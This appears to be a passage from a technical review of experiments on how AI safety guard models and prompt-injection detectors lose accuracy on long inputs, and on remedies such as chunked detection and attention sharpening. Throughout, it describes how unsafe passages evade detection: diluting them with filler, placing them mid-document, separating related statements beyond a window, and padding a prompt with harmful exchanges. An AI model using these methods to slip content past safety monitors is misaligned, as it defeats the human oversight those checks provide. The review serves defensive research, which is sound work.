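Overlap helps only when the related statements are close together. If at least 511 tokens of neutral text separate them, no 512-token segment can include parts of both, even with a stride of one. Every segment of the unsafe document (A1 with B1) then also appears in one of the safe documents (A1 with B2 or A2 with B1), so a guard that passes all the segments of both safe documents must pass the unsafe one too. This is an instance of suffix substitution, which *Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning* (2017) uses to define the patterns that a checker can recognize through a fixed-size window.

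The proof applies to systems that keep only a danger score for each segment, so one way to avoid the problem is to keep more information. *MLRegTest* (2023), a benchmark of formal patterns, includes rules such as "if one string appears, another must appear somewhere too". A checker that reads through small windows can enforce such a rule if it remembers which strings it has seen. Xu and colleagues give a similar example, in which workers each read one segment of a long list to find the second-smallest number overall. Each worker must return the two smallest numbers in its segment, because the answer may be the smallest number in its segment rather than the second-smallest. A guard would likewise have to pass on what it found in each segment, and someone would have to decide in advance which details might matter.

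## Controlled experiments on detection accuracy and input length

Because of how attention is computed, a guard reading a whole document should have more trouble detecting a short unsafe passage as the harmless text around it grows. Chen and colleagues tested this prediction on 13 guard models in an experiment they published in August 2026. They ran two of the models, both versions of Qwen3Guard, at both a strict and a loose setting, for a total of 15 configurations.

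### Building the test inputs

Chen and colleagues took short passages with known labels from 17 public safety benchmarks. Some passages were user prompts, and others were prompts with a model's answer. In most of these benchmarks, the average passage is shorter than 300 words.

The researchers sampled 500,000 English Wikipedia articles for filler and cut them into chunks of up to 2,048 characters. They ran several guards on every chunk and discarded any that at least one guard classified as unsafe. They padded each labeled passage with the remaining chunks to one of eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words, and placed the passage at the start, at the end or at one of three points between. At each length, they tested the guards on 2,200 unsafe inputs and 1,600 safe ones.

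The safe and unsafe inputs were equally long, so no guard could tell them apart by length. Other tests lack this control. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined the usual way of testing activation probes on AgentDojo, where a planted instruction normally makes a tool's output longer. They built a simple classifier that used only four numbers for position in the conversation and three for text lengths. Without using the model's internal states or the content of the text, it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. When they compared each attack with the same moment in an attack-free run, the AUROC fell to 0.65 to 0.75. Activation probes trained in the usual way had learned similar shortcuts, and they flagged a median of 80% of the attack-free moments in applications included in their training.

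### How far detection fell

The table gives unsafe recall, in percent, for eight of the 15 configurations. The last column gives the percentage of safe inputs that each guard passed at the shortest and longest lengths.

| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | Safe inputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 | 81.1 → 79.9 |
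| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 | 67.2 → 77.8 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.4 | 78.5 | 63.3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 81.5 → 89.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 | 84.8 → 95.3 |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 78.1 | 69.1 | 36.9 | 14.1 | 16.9 | 86.3 → 54.1 |
| NemotronReasoning-4B | 77.2 | 59.8 | 23.6 | 19.8 | 14.6 | 89.3 → 98.9 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 83.8 → 56.9 |
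| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5 | 21.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.8 → 100.0 |
| Mean of all 15 | 73.1 | 60.8 | 43.8 | 31.2 | 23.0 | 86.7 → 88.0 |

At the longest length, WildGuard flagged two of the 2,200 unsafe inputs. More than half of the average fall had happened by 4,096 words, which is roughly 5,500 tokens, or two to four PDF pages by Anthropic's estimate. Operators can therefore encounter this problem with documents only a few pages long.

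The ranking on short inputs is a poor guide to the ranking on long ones. WildGuard beat GPT-OSS-SafeGuard by almost three points at 256 words and trailed it by 68 points at 4,096. It is unclear why GPT-OSS-SafeGuard was so much steadier. It was the largest guard in the test, but the second largest, LlamaGuard4-12B, ended at 7.3%. Writing out reasoning before the verdict doesn't explain it either, since GuardReasoner and NemotronReasoning both do that and ended 30 points apart.

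Chen and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic, which is true of the average, but three guards recovered slightly at the longest lengths. They also report that the average share of safe inputs passed fell by 1.3 points, although the figures in their table average to a rise of 1.3 points. The average changed little because eleven configurations passed more safe inputs as length grew, by about eight points on average, while the other four passed fewer. Those four are the ones that often failed to give a verdict in the required format.

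Part of the recall the eleven guards lost comes from a shift toward answering "safe", which a lower threshold could partly reverse. Qwen3Guard-Gen's two settings allow a rough estimate of how much of the loss this shift explains. Its middle label, "controversial", counts as unsafe at the strict setting and as safe at the loose one. At 32,768 words, the strict setting flagged 4.8% of safe inputs and caught 33.5% of unsafe ones. At 256 words, the loose setting had a similar false positive rate, 3.6%, and caught 56.5%. With false positives roughly level, recall fell by about 23 points, compared with 54 points when the strict setting is used at both lengths. The guard therefore became both more lenient on long inputs and worse at telling safe from unsafe.

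### Verdicts that software cannot read

At 32,768 words, several classifiers sometimes broke the required output format. The share of unreadable outputs was 39.7% for WildGuard, 36.0% for NemotronGuardV3, 7.5% for NemotronGuardV2 and 6.5% for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard. Chen and colleagues counted every such output as wrong, so it was scored as a miss if the input was unsafe and a false alarm if it was safe.

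An operator's software would have to treat all unreadable verdicts alike because it has no correct labels to check them against. Blocking every input with an unreadable verdict would raise WildGuard's unsafe recall at the longest length from 0.1% to between 37% and 69%, but it would also block 43% of safe inputs. At the lower end of that range, the system would block a larger share of safe inputs than of unsafe ones.

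The scoring rule also affects the best performer, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard. Unreadable outputs could account for up to 11 of the 15 points it lost. A developer might recover some of those points by rerunning the guard or parsing its output more leniently, but neither would help with a guard that wrongly returns a well-formed "safe".

### Guards tested beyond their windows

A guard may fail on a long input simply because the input exceeds its context window, and this confounds some of the results above. An input of 32,768 words, for example, is around 44,000 tokens, at about four tokens for every three words.

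ShieldGemma is built on Gemma 2, which has a context length of 8,192 tokens according to *Gemma 2* (2024). NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) lists a context length of up to 8K tokens for NemotronGuardV3. NemotronReasoning-4B is built on the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which supports 128K tokens according to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) lists 32K tokens for PolyGuard's base model and for the instruction-tuned version of WildGuard's base model.

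The next table uses these figures to find the longest input in the previous table that fits inside each window.

| Guard | Window in tokens | Longest input that fits | Recall at 256 words | Recall at that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 8,192 | 4,096 words | 41.5% | 6.7% |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 8K | 4,096 words | 78.1% | 36.9% |
| WildGuard-7B | 32K | 16,384 words | 86.4% | 2.3% |
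| PolyGuard-7B | 32K | 16,384 words | 91.9% | 74.4% |
| NemotronReasoning-4B | 128K | 32,768 words | 77.2% | 14.6% |

ShieldGemma's zero recall at 16,384 and 32,768 words provides little evidence about dilution, because those inputs were two to five times longer than its window. The same caution applies to NemotronGuardV3's results on long inputs. But four of these five guards had already lost more than half of their recall on inputs that fit within their windows, and NemotronReasoning's inputs all fit. PolyGuard, the exception, lost 17.5 points up to 16,384 words and another 24 at the one length beyond 32K tokens, so exceeding the window may explain much of its final drop.

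A guard's context window can be far longer than the text it was trained on. Chen and colleagues note that developers train and test guards almost entirely on short text, yet a guard can inherit a 128K-token window from its base model.

### Separating dilution from length

Padding an unsafe passage with harmless filler lengthens the input and also reduces the passage's share of it. To separate these two effects, Chen and colleagues built control inputs of the same length that contained only the unsafe passage, repeated to fill the space.

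Mean unsafe recall fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768 with filler, and from 85.4% to 67.5% with repetition. These averages exclude the two loose settings of Qwen3Guard, so they differ slightly from those in the table. Using repetition instead of filler reduced the loss by about two thirds, from 51 points to 18. The remaining 18 points must come from something other than dilution, such as inputs that exceed a guard's window.

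In the control, repeating the passage hundreds of times removes the filler but also gives a guard hundreds of chances to detect it. A guard that fails to process most of a very long input correctly might still detect one copy. The split of two thirds to one third is therefore approximate, and the true effect of length may be larger than 18 points.

Chen and colleagues also grouped the padded inputs by the share of words that belonged to the unsafe passage. For prompts, recall was 73.7% when the share was at least half and 31.7% when it was below 0.5%. For answers, recall fell from 83.5% to 33.6%. These figures alone cannot separate the effect of share from that of length, because the inputs with the smallest shares were also the longest.

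Ghorbanpour and Fraser held input length fixed and varied only the share of harmful sentences, testing three general-purpose models, LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They assembled numbered lists of sentences, mostly from social media and Wikipedia comments, and asked each model for the numbers of the hateful, offensive or toxic ones. At every length from 600 to 6,000 tokens, LLaMA-3's recall (the fraction of harmful sentences it found) increased as their share rose from 5% to 50%. When they instead kept the number of harmful sentences constant and added harmless ones, both recall and precision (the share of flagged sentences that were harmful) fell. The other two models behaved similarly.

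This supports dilution with different models, different text and a different task, but it cannot be used to predict how often a guard would miss a harmful document. The models had to find every harmful sentence, and at least one in twenty sentences in these lists was harmful. A model could overlook many of them and still correctly judge that the list contained something harmful. The models estimated the number of harmful sentences fairly well but often picked the wrong ones.

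Ghorbanpour and Fraser also found that checking one sentence at a time can produce many false positives. LLaMA-3 caught 98.4% of the toxic sentences this way, but only 28% of the sentences it flagged were toxic. In lists of 600 to 1,500 tokens, precision could be higher than on single sentences, although recall was lower. Some surrounding text seems to help a model judge what is unusual.

### Where the passage sits

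The scores in the main table average over five passage positions, and results differed widely between them. For unsafe prompts of 256 words, guards did about 7 points better when the passage was at the start or end than in the three middle positions. At 16,384 words, the gap was 31 points. Language models often show this pattern, known as "lost in the middle", in other tasks.

For unsafe answers, the gap grew from almost nothing to 18 points, and only the start kept a clear advantage. Chen and colleagues suggest that guards learn to detect a user's request at either end of a message but classify an answer mainly by its beginning. The advantage of the end position shrank for prompts too at 32,768 words, where recall was 31.3%, down from 55.5% at half that length.

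Position also affects some guards more than others. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, the gap between the edges and the middle was 44 points for NemotronReasoning and 38 for both GuardReasoner and YuFeng-XGuard-8B. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard were much less sensitive to position, while WildGuard and ShieldGemma missed nearly everything at every position.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that LLaMA-3 detected harmful sentences best when they were in the first third of a 1,500-token list, less well in the middle third and worst in the last. Detection was therefore better at the beginning in both experiments, but better at the end in only one. An operator cannot assume that a particular guard will reliably detect harmful content at the end of an input without testing it.

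### What the filler contains

Chen and colleagues chose the Wikipedia chunks at random for half of the padded inputs, and used the chunks most similar in topic to the passage for the other half. Recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher with related filler, at every length and for every guard except GPT-OSS-SafeGuard. They think that text on a sensitive topic makes the guard more likely to flag the input.

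The result probably doesn't contradict the theoretical argument that near matches compete for attention, because the filtering had removed any chunk that at least one filtering guard flagged as unsafe. A Wikipedia passage on the history of explosives can be close in topic to a dangerous request without resembling it in form, whereas many sentences in a chemistry handbook do resemble such requests. The comparison also covers only unsafe inputs, so related filler may have made the guards more likely to flag harmless documents too.

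Chen and colleagues repeated the test on six guards with three other kinds of filler to see whether the decline occurred only with English Wikipedia text.

| Filler | Recall at 256 words | At 2,048 | At 32,768 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real chatbot conversations | 68.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% | −41.3 |
| Source code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 49.0% | −34.7 |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 51.0% | 38.7% | −33.0 |

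Recall fell steadily in all three. Even at 256 words, the same passages were easier to find in code than in conversation, perhaps because ordinary sentences stand out more among lines of code than among other people's chat messages. Each percentage comes from only 50 unsafe inputs, shown to six guards. The declines are too large to be due to chance, but the differences between them could easily be.

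All of these inputs are still artificial. The harmful passage has no connection to the text around it, and the filler is a string of unrelated chunks rather than a document with an argument. This could make detection easier, since an abrupt change of subject is a clue. Ghorbanpour and Fraser make a related point about their own lists, which did not require the models to track harmful content through a flowing narrative. It could also make detection harder, because a real document containing dangerous instructions usually has other signs of its purpose, such as a title or a materials list.

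The filtering probably makes the false positive rates too low. Real uploads include court records, medical notes and news reports about violence, some of which the filter would have removed.

Moving a passage into a document can also change its correct label. A harmful question typed into a chatbot is a request, but on page 12 of an encyclopedia extract it might be a quotation. Chen and colleagues kept the original label in every case, so some of the recorded misses may be defensible for a guard that is supposed to judge what the user wants.

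The passages are harmful requests and answers, not planted instructions, so the accuracy of injection detectors may change with length at a different rate.

### From attention to verdict

Recall figures show that harmless text weakens detection, but not how. To find out, Chen and colleagues examined the internals of six guards (LlamaGuard3-8B, NemotronGuardV2, NemotronGuardV3, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard-Gen and YuFeng-XGuard) and traced the signal through three stages.

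They first examined the last token of the input, from which the guard produces its verdict. They measured how much of this token's attention went to the unsafe passage, the filler and the guard's own instructions, averaging over all attention heads and layers. As length increased from 256 to 32,768 words, attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while attention to the filler rose. In the repeated-passage control, attention to unsafe text rose.

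A passage's share of the words falls by a factor of 128 over the same range, much more than the drop in attention. The toy softmax model, which gives the relevant tokens a fixed advantage, predicts a steeper loss of attention than was observed. The heads described below help explain the difference.

At the next stage, the researchers measured each guard's score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe". This margin is positive when the guard is about to answer "unsafe". On padded inputs, it shrank for all six guards, and for several of them, many inputs with a positive margin at 256 words had a negative one at 32,768 words. On repeated passages, the margin showed no general decline. Recall on repeated passages still fell by 18 points across the larger group of guards, so most of that loss probably came from guards outside these six, such as ShieldGemma and WildGuard.

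The last stage is the verdict, which recall measures. Chen and colleagues calculated the correlations between attention, margin and recall across 48 data points, one for each guard at each length. Even after they removed the trend with length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The margin determines the verdict almost by definition, so the highest of the three correlations is unsurprising. The 48 points also come from only six guards, with eight points each. If some guards attend more to unsafe passages and also have higher recall, that alone would produce a correlation, regardless of how each guard changes as inputs grow. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are consistent with a causal chain but do not prove one.

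### Specialized attention heads

The guards rely heavily on a few attention heads to find the unsafe passage. In each guard, the 5% of heads that attended to the passage most supplied between 28% and 52% of all the attention it received.

Chen and colleagues then looked for heads that focus on the unsafe passage at every length. They divided each head's attention per token on the passage by its attention per token on the filler. A ratio near 1 means that the head attends about equally to tokens in both, and a high ratio means that it attends much more to those in the passage. They ranked the heads by this ratio at each length and kept the 5% with the best average rank. Most were between 40% and 70% of the way through the model's layers.

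Safety training seems to have strengthened these heads more than it created them. Chen and colleagues compared each guard with the general-purpose model it was built on and found that the heads ranked in a similar order in both, with rank correlations of at least 0.74. But in the guards, the top 5% of heads accounted for a larger share of the attention to the passage, by 8 to 20 percentage points at the longest length.

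To test for cause and effect, Chen and colleagues changed which text was visible to the guards in inputs of 8,192 words or more. With the whole input visible, the six guards caught 47.8% of unsafe inputs. Recall rose to 70.2% when the filler was masked, leaving only the unsafe passage and the guard's instructions visible. It fell to 24.0% when an equal amount of random filler was left visible instead of the passage, so shortening the visible text did not by itself explain the improvement. Masking the filler provides stronger evidence than the correlations because the unsafe passage stayed the same and only the filler's visibility changed.

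The 24.0% is puzzling because the guards flagged those inputs even though the unsafe passage was masked. The masking may have left traces of the passage in the model's processing of nearby filler, or the altered input may itself have caused false alarms. If so, false alarms could also account for some of the 70.2%. Applying the same masking to safe inputs would help distinguish between these explanations.

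In a separate test, Chen and colleagues multiplied the attention that the specialized heads gave to the unsafe passage. Doubling it raised recall by 1.5 points, and increasing it eightfold raised recall by 6.4 points. Boosting the same number of random heads made almost no difference, so the specialized heads do influence the verdict. But boosting them recovered less than a third as much recall as masking the filler did. Other heads or later stages of processing must account for much of the loss.

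Every layer can attend to the whole input in the six guards in this analysis, but not in the two Gemma-based guards, which the analysis leaves out. According to *Gemma 2*, every other layer of that model can look back only 4,096 tokens, and in the model that *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes, five of every six layers attend only to nearby text. In such models, fewer layers can draw directly on a passage far from the end of the input when producing the verdict. NemotronReasoning, which uses Gemma 3, had the largest gap between edge and middle positions, but one guard is too little evidence to attribute the gap to this design. The analysis also leaves out GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, so it cannot show what protects a guard from dilution.

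### A guard that compares internal states

kNNGuard, a different type of guard that needs no training, also gets worse with length, partly for another reason. The operator stores the internal states that a language model produces for 50 allowed and 50 rejected example prompts. To judge a new prompt, kNNGuard takes the model's internal state at the last token, finds the 13 closest stored examples, and takes a weighted vote in which closer examples count for more. It repeats this at nine layers and combines the results. A second branch does the same with a small text encoder, MiniLM, which reads only the first 256 tokens.

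*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) reports November 2026 tests of kNNGuard with two language models of about four billion parameters. The tasks were to detect harmful content and to decide whether an answer was supported by the document that came with it. All stored examples were at most 256 tokens long. The table shows the AUROC of the branch that uses internal states.

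| Task and model | Up to 256 tokens | 257 to 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.777 | 0.736 | 0.587 |
| Harmful content, Gemma-4-E4B | 0.706 | 0.628 | 0.521 |
| Unsupported answers, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.995 | 0.725 | 0.598 |
| Unsupported answers, Gemma-4-E4B | 0.992 | 0.695 | 0.513 |

On the longest inputs, none of which exceeded 6,459 tokens, the scores were close to chance, so moving the threshold would not have helped.

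Ronchetti's main explanation is that a model's internal states change with the length of the input, regardless of its content. On the answer-checking task, Ronchetti compared the average states of the stored allowed examples and new allowed inputs. With Qwen3.5-4B, their similarity was 0.84 for short inputs, 0.18 for medium ones and 0.26 for long ones, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. A long harmless prompt is therefore far from the short harmless examples it should match. When Ronchetti replaced the stored examples with longer ones, the average AUROC for long harmful content rose from 0.554 to 0.722, which supports this explanation for that task.

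The shift cannot be the whole story, since medium inputs had moved further than long ones, yet kNNGuard judged the medium ones more accurately.

 

The groups also differed in more than length, because the longer inputs were different prompts, not padded versions of the short ones. In the answer-checking task, the short stored examples came from one dataset and the test inputs from six, so some of the apparent effect of length may be due to subject matter or style. Ronchetti also cites dilution as a cause, since one internal state has to summarize thousands of tokens.

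### When reading only the beginning works

The MiniLM branch gave the opposite result on harmful content. It read only the first 256 tokens of each long prompt, yet its AUROC was 0.811 and 0.758 on the two sets of long prompts, far higher than that of the branch that processed the whole text. When Ronchetti scored different parts of the prompts separately, the first, middle and last 256 tokens in one set gave AUROCs of 0.827, 0.834 and 0.808. The harmful topic ran through the whole prompt, so almost any part was enough to detect it. Truncation also kept every input at the length of the stored examples, which avoided the shift in internal states.

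A benchmark whose long prompts are harmful throughout would make truncation look safe. Such prompts resemble several pages a user has written about a dangerous project, rather than a long report with one planted sentence. Before trusting a good result on "long prompts", an operator should find out how much of each prompt is harmful.

In the answer-checking task, the document came first and the question and answer came last. MiniLM's input limit cut off the question in more than 60% of medium inputs and in every long one, and its scores on long inputs were no better than chance. Truncation was not the only cause, because MiniLM was also close to chance on short inputs that fit within the limit, where comparing the answer with its source still took more than a general impression of the topic.

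### Long inputs and the protected model

LongSafety, a benchmark by Lu and colleagues, measures how safely the protected model responds to long inputs, while the other experiments in this section measure whether a detector notices unsafe text. According to Ghorbanpour and Fraser's summary, models respond less safely as inputs get longer. Most of the 16 models in the benchmark responded safely less than 55% of the time, and safe responses to short prompts did not guarantee safe responses to long ones.

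An unsafe input that the guard misses does not always lead to harm, because the protected model may still refuse it. But the two may not fail independently. If the guard misses 20% of unsafe inputs and the protected model mishandles 10%, then 2% will get past both when their failures are independent. If both tend to fail on the same long documents, the figure could be as high as 10%.

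## Controlled experiments on splitting long inputs

If harmless text weakens a guard's response to an unsafe passage, splitting the document into short segments should help, because the passage makes up a larger share of its segment than of the whole document. Chen and colleagues tested this on the six guards whose internals they had examined, with Qwen3Guard-Gen at its strict setting.

### Chunked detection

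Their method, chunked detection, has four steps:

1. The guard reads the whole input. If it answers "unsafe", that verdict is final.
2. Otherwise, the software looks up the best setting for an input of that length and type (a prompt or an answer). The setting is either a segment size of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words, or an instruction not to split.
3. The software cuts the input into segments of that size, with no overlap, and the guard classifies each one separately.
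4. The software combines the verdicts with the any-segment rule.

Chen and colleagues chose the settings that gave each guard the highest F1 on 70% of the labeled passages, then tested those settings on the other 30%. F1 combines precision P (the share of flagged inputs that are unsafe) and recall R (the share of unsafe inputs that are flagged) in the formula 2PR/(P + R). A guard with 80% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 61.5 on a scale of 0 to 100.

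As inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the six guards' average F1 fell from 82.7 to 40.2 without splitting, but only from 85.0 to 79.4 with chunked detection. Chunked detection also raised average F1 with other kinds of filler, by 24 points in chatbot conversations, 17 in Chinese Wikipedia text and 12 in source code.

Choosing the setting by length added little. Across five test sets, a single fixed setting raised the average score from 61.8 to 82.2, and the full procedure raised it to 83.6. An operator could therefore get most of the benefit without a lookup table.

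A fixed segment size slightly lowers F1 on short inputs. On 256-word inputs, the four segment sizes gave an average F1 of 81.5 to 81.9, about a point below the unaided guards. Splitting can't explain the whole drop, because segments of 256 or 512 words leave a 256-word input whole. The lookup table can avoid the drop by leaving short inputs alone.

### The cost in false alarms

The next table gives the average false positive rate of the six guards for each segment size. The unaided rates come from the same guards' results on safe inputs in the main experiment.

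| Words in input | Unaided | 512-word segments | 256-word | 128-word | 64-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 14.7% | 14.2% | 14.2% | 17.8% | 21.8% |
| 1,024 | 16.3% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 24.9% | 30.8% |
| 4,096 | 18.6% | 22.2% | 27.8% | 35.2% | 44.3% |
| 16,384 | 17.0% | 29.7% | 39.1% | 48.9% | 64.2% |
| 32,768 | 15.8% | 34.9% | 45.4% | 57.7% | 75.5% |

False alarms rise with the number of segments, as the formula for the any-segment rule predicts. Most segments contain only Wikipedia text, which the guards rarely flagged. If errors were independent, the rise from one 512-word segment to 64 would imply a false positive rate of about 0.4% per added segment. Ordinary uploads would probably cause more false alarms than this filtered text.

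Splitting still improved the guards' ability to tell safe inputs from unsafe ones. For 32,768-word inputs split into 512-word segments, the F1 and false positive rate imply an average recall of about 79%, up from 29% without splitting. Flagging extra inputs at random until the false positive rate reached 35% would have raised recall only to about 45%.

The full procedure avoids the worst settings in the table, but on the held-out passages it still raised the average false positive rate across all lengths from 16.9% to 29.4%. Chen and colleagues call this a controlled trade-off and point out that precision fell only from 82.4% to 80.3%. However, more than half of their test inputs were unsafe. If only ten of 10,000 uploads were unsafe, the guards would wrongly flag about 2,940 harmless ones with splitting, up from 1,690 without it. Even if the guards also caught all ten unsafe uploads, only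 about one flag in 300 would be correct. An operator would need a much stricter threshold for each segment, and the experiment doesn't show how much that would reduce recall.

### Sharpening attention instead of splitting

Chen and colleagues also tried an alternative that counters dilution inside the guard, called attention-head sharpening. It adjusts the small set of heads that focus on unsafe passages at every input length. Before the softmax step, it divides these heads' relevance scores by a number below one. Dividing by 0.5, for example, doubles every gap between scores.

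In the toy model of attention, doubling a token's advantage over 10,000 irrelevant tokens from 5 to 10 raises its share of attention from 1.5% to 69%. The method doesn't require knowing where the unsafe passage is, but it works only if the chosen heads already score that passage above the rest. Too strong an adjustment can hurt performance, as when dividing by 0.1 in the top 10% of heads reduced F1 at 256 words from 82.7 to 79.0.

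The table compares the average F1 of the unaided guards with their average F1 under one fixed setting of each method. The sharpening column uses the top 10% of heads and divides their scores by 0.5.

| Words in input | Unaided | 128-word segments | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 83.7 |
| 512 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 83.1 |
| 1,024 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| 2,048 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 76.8 |
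| 4,096 | 59.8 | 79.8 | 74.2 |
| 8,192 | 52.7 | 79.0 | 67.7 |
| 32,768 | 40.2 | 77.4 | 56.2 |

Sharpening did slightly better than splitting on inputs up to about 1,000 words, and splitting did better on all longer inputs. At 32,768 words, sharpening recovered less than half as much F1 as splitting did.

Sharpening also used fewer tokens than splitting on long inputs. When the researchers chose settings by length, sharpening processed 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens as a single ordinary reading, while splitting processed 1.4 times as many on the shortest inputs and 2.9 times as many on the longest. Both methods begin with an ordinary reading and continue only if the guard doesn't flag the input. Sharpening then needs one more reading, whereas splitting repeats the guard's instructions with every segment. Sharpening also caused fewer false alarms, with a rate of 21.9% on the held-out passages.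 But it requires access to the guard's internal calculations, so customers of a closed commercial service can't use it.

### Which guards gained

Three of the five test sets are the held-out passages and two collections of model answers padded with Wikipedia text. The other two contain long attacks, one filling prompts with examples of harmful exchanges and the other placing a harmful request inside harmless machine-written text. The next table gives each guard's average change in points across the five sets, using F1 for the first three and recall for the two attack sets, which have no safe inputs.

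| Guard | With splitting | With sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | +40.0 | +28.1 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | +22.7 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| PolyGuard-7B | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Average | +21.8 | +12.6 |

PolyGuard gained nothing overall from splitting. It improved by about two points on the held-out passages but lost 0.5 and 2.2 points on the two sets of padded answers. It already flagged nearly all unsafe passages and a third of safe ones on short inputs, so splitting could add little except more false alarms. Qwen3Guard improved by about five points on the held-out passages and four on the hidden requests, but its scores on the padded answers didn't change.

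YuFeng-XGuard's average gain is misleading because most of it comes from one test set, the prompts filled with harmful exchanges. Without splitting, 88% of the model's outputs on that set were unreadable because it imitated the exchanges instead of giving a verdict. Splitting raised its recall there from 11% to 100%. Its average gain on the other four sets was six points.

Unreadable verdicts probably explain part of the improvement in other guards too. Chunked detection can add flags but can't remove any, because a first verdict of "unsafe" is final. Yet on one set of padded answers, the average false positive rate fell slightly, from 24.9% to 23.7%. The most likely reason is that the researchers scored unreadable first verdicts on safe inputs as false alarms, and the guards then gave readable "safe" verdicts on the segments. An operator whose guard reliably follows its output format may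 therefore benefit less than the averages suggest.

When the software split the prompts filled with harmful exchanges, all six guards caught every prompt. This was an easy test for splitting, because almost any segment of such a prompt contains something harmful. With splitting, average recall on the harder test, the hidden requests, rose from 65% to 81%.

### Repairs to kNNGuard

To repair kNNGuard, the detector that compares a language model's internal states with those of stored examples, Ronchetti used one set of examples for inputs of up to 256 tokens and another, taken from texts of more than 512 tokens, for all longer inputs. This raised AUROC on long harmful prompts from 0.554 to 0.722, as mentioned earlier. A single set that mixed short and long examples reached only 0.672 and made the complete detector slightly worse on short prompts.

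Ronchetti then added windowed scores. The software takes the internal state at every 256th token, scores each state against the longer examples, and averages the two highest scores. AUROC rose again, to 0.828. Using only the highest score gave 0.815.

This differs from splitting the text because a language model reads from left to right, so its state at token 2,560 reflects all the text up to that point, not just the latest 256 tokens. The software can collect every score in one reading, but earlier harmless text may still dilute the later scores.

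These prompts were harmful throughout, so the improvement also doesn't prove that windows can find a short harmful passage. Truncation did better than windows. With the longer set of examples, the text encoder that read only the first 256 tokens had an AUROC of 0.894. The complete detector, which combines both branches, scored 0.886 with this encoder and 0.853 with windows, though the version with windows used a different encoder.

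The repairs did little to improve checks of whether a long passage supported an answer. On inputs of more than 1,000 tokens, AUROC rose from 0.556 to 0.607 with longer examples, but fell to 0.562 with windowed scores. The answer came at the end of each input, so the model computed every earlier state before it had processed the answer. For the text encoder, Ronchetti attached the question and answer to every window of the passage, but AUROC was still only 0.467. That encoder had also failed on short inputs, so splitting was not its main problem.

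Performance was easier to improve on inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens. The mixed set of examples raised the AUROC for answer-checking from 0.710 to 0.853 without splitting the inputs into windows. The model could still compare the answer with the passage when it received both together and had suitable examples.

### DeFuse from 20 to 2,000 words

DeFuse searches overlapping 15-word windows of a document for planted instructions. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested it on documents of seven lengths. At each length, they used 500 harmless documents and 500 with an instruction inserted in the middle.

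| Words | AUROC | Attacks caught with no false positives | False positive rate needed to catch every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0000 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 99.2% | 3.0% |
| 250 | 0.9997 | 98.2% | 13.0% |
| 500 | 0.9996 | 96.2% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.9986 | 95.4% | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.9978 | 96.8% | 29.6% |

The AUROC and the last column can differ this much because AUROC is an average over pairs of documents, whereas the last column depends on a single attack. At each length, there are 250,000 ways to pair an attack with a harmless document. An AUROC of 0.9978 means that the harmless document scored higher in about 550 of those pairs. To catch every attack, the operator has to set the threshold low enough to catch the lowest-scoring one. At 2,000 words, that threshold also flagged 148 of the 500 harmless documents. The pairs formed by that attack and those 148 documents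 are only 0.06% of the total, so they barely affect the AUROC.

A threshold just above the highest harmless score would have caught 484 of the 500 attacks at that length. Nearly all the false alarms therefore come from setting the threshold low enough to catch the last 16. The dependence on one attack may also explain why the last column falls at 500 words before rising again.

Szczepaniak and colleagues set these thresholds on the test documents themselves, which an operator can't do with future uploads. They also tried a more realistic approach, setting the threshold for a 5% false positive rate on a collection of emails and then applying it to other texts. On government reports with a median length of 6,690 words, this threshold flagged 83.9% of harmless documents, although the AUROC was still 0.9939. When they cut the reports to 100 words and set the threshold on emails of the same length,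 the false positive rate was 5.5%, so the main problem was the number of windows rather than the unfamiliar subject matter.

Planting the instruction at the start, middle or end of a 100-word document made no measurable difference. The length test did not include a version of DeFuse that read each document whole, so it can't show how much of the accuracy came from splitting. Its attacks also came from the same generator as the training data. In a separate test on 100-word documents, DeFuse caught 88% of attacks built from phrases absent from training, at a false positive rate of 4.7%. The researchers did not test an attacker who rewords instructions to avoid detection.

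### Truncation compared with scanning

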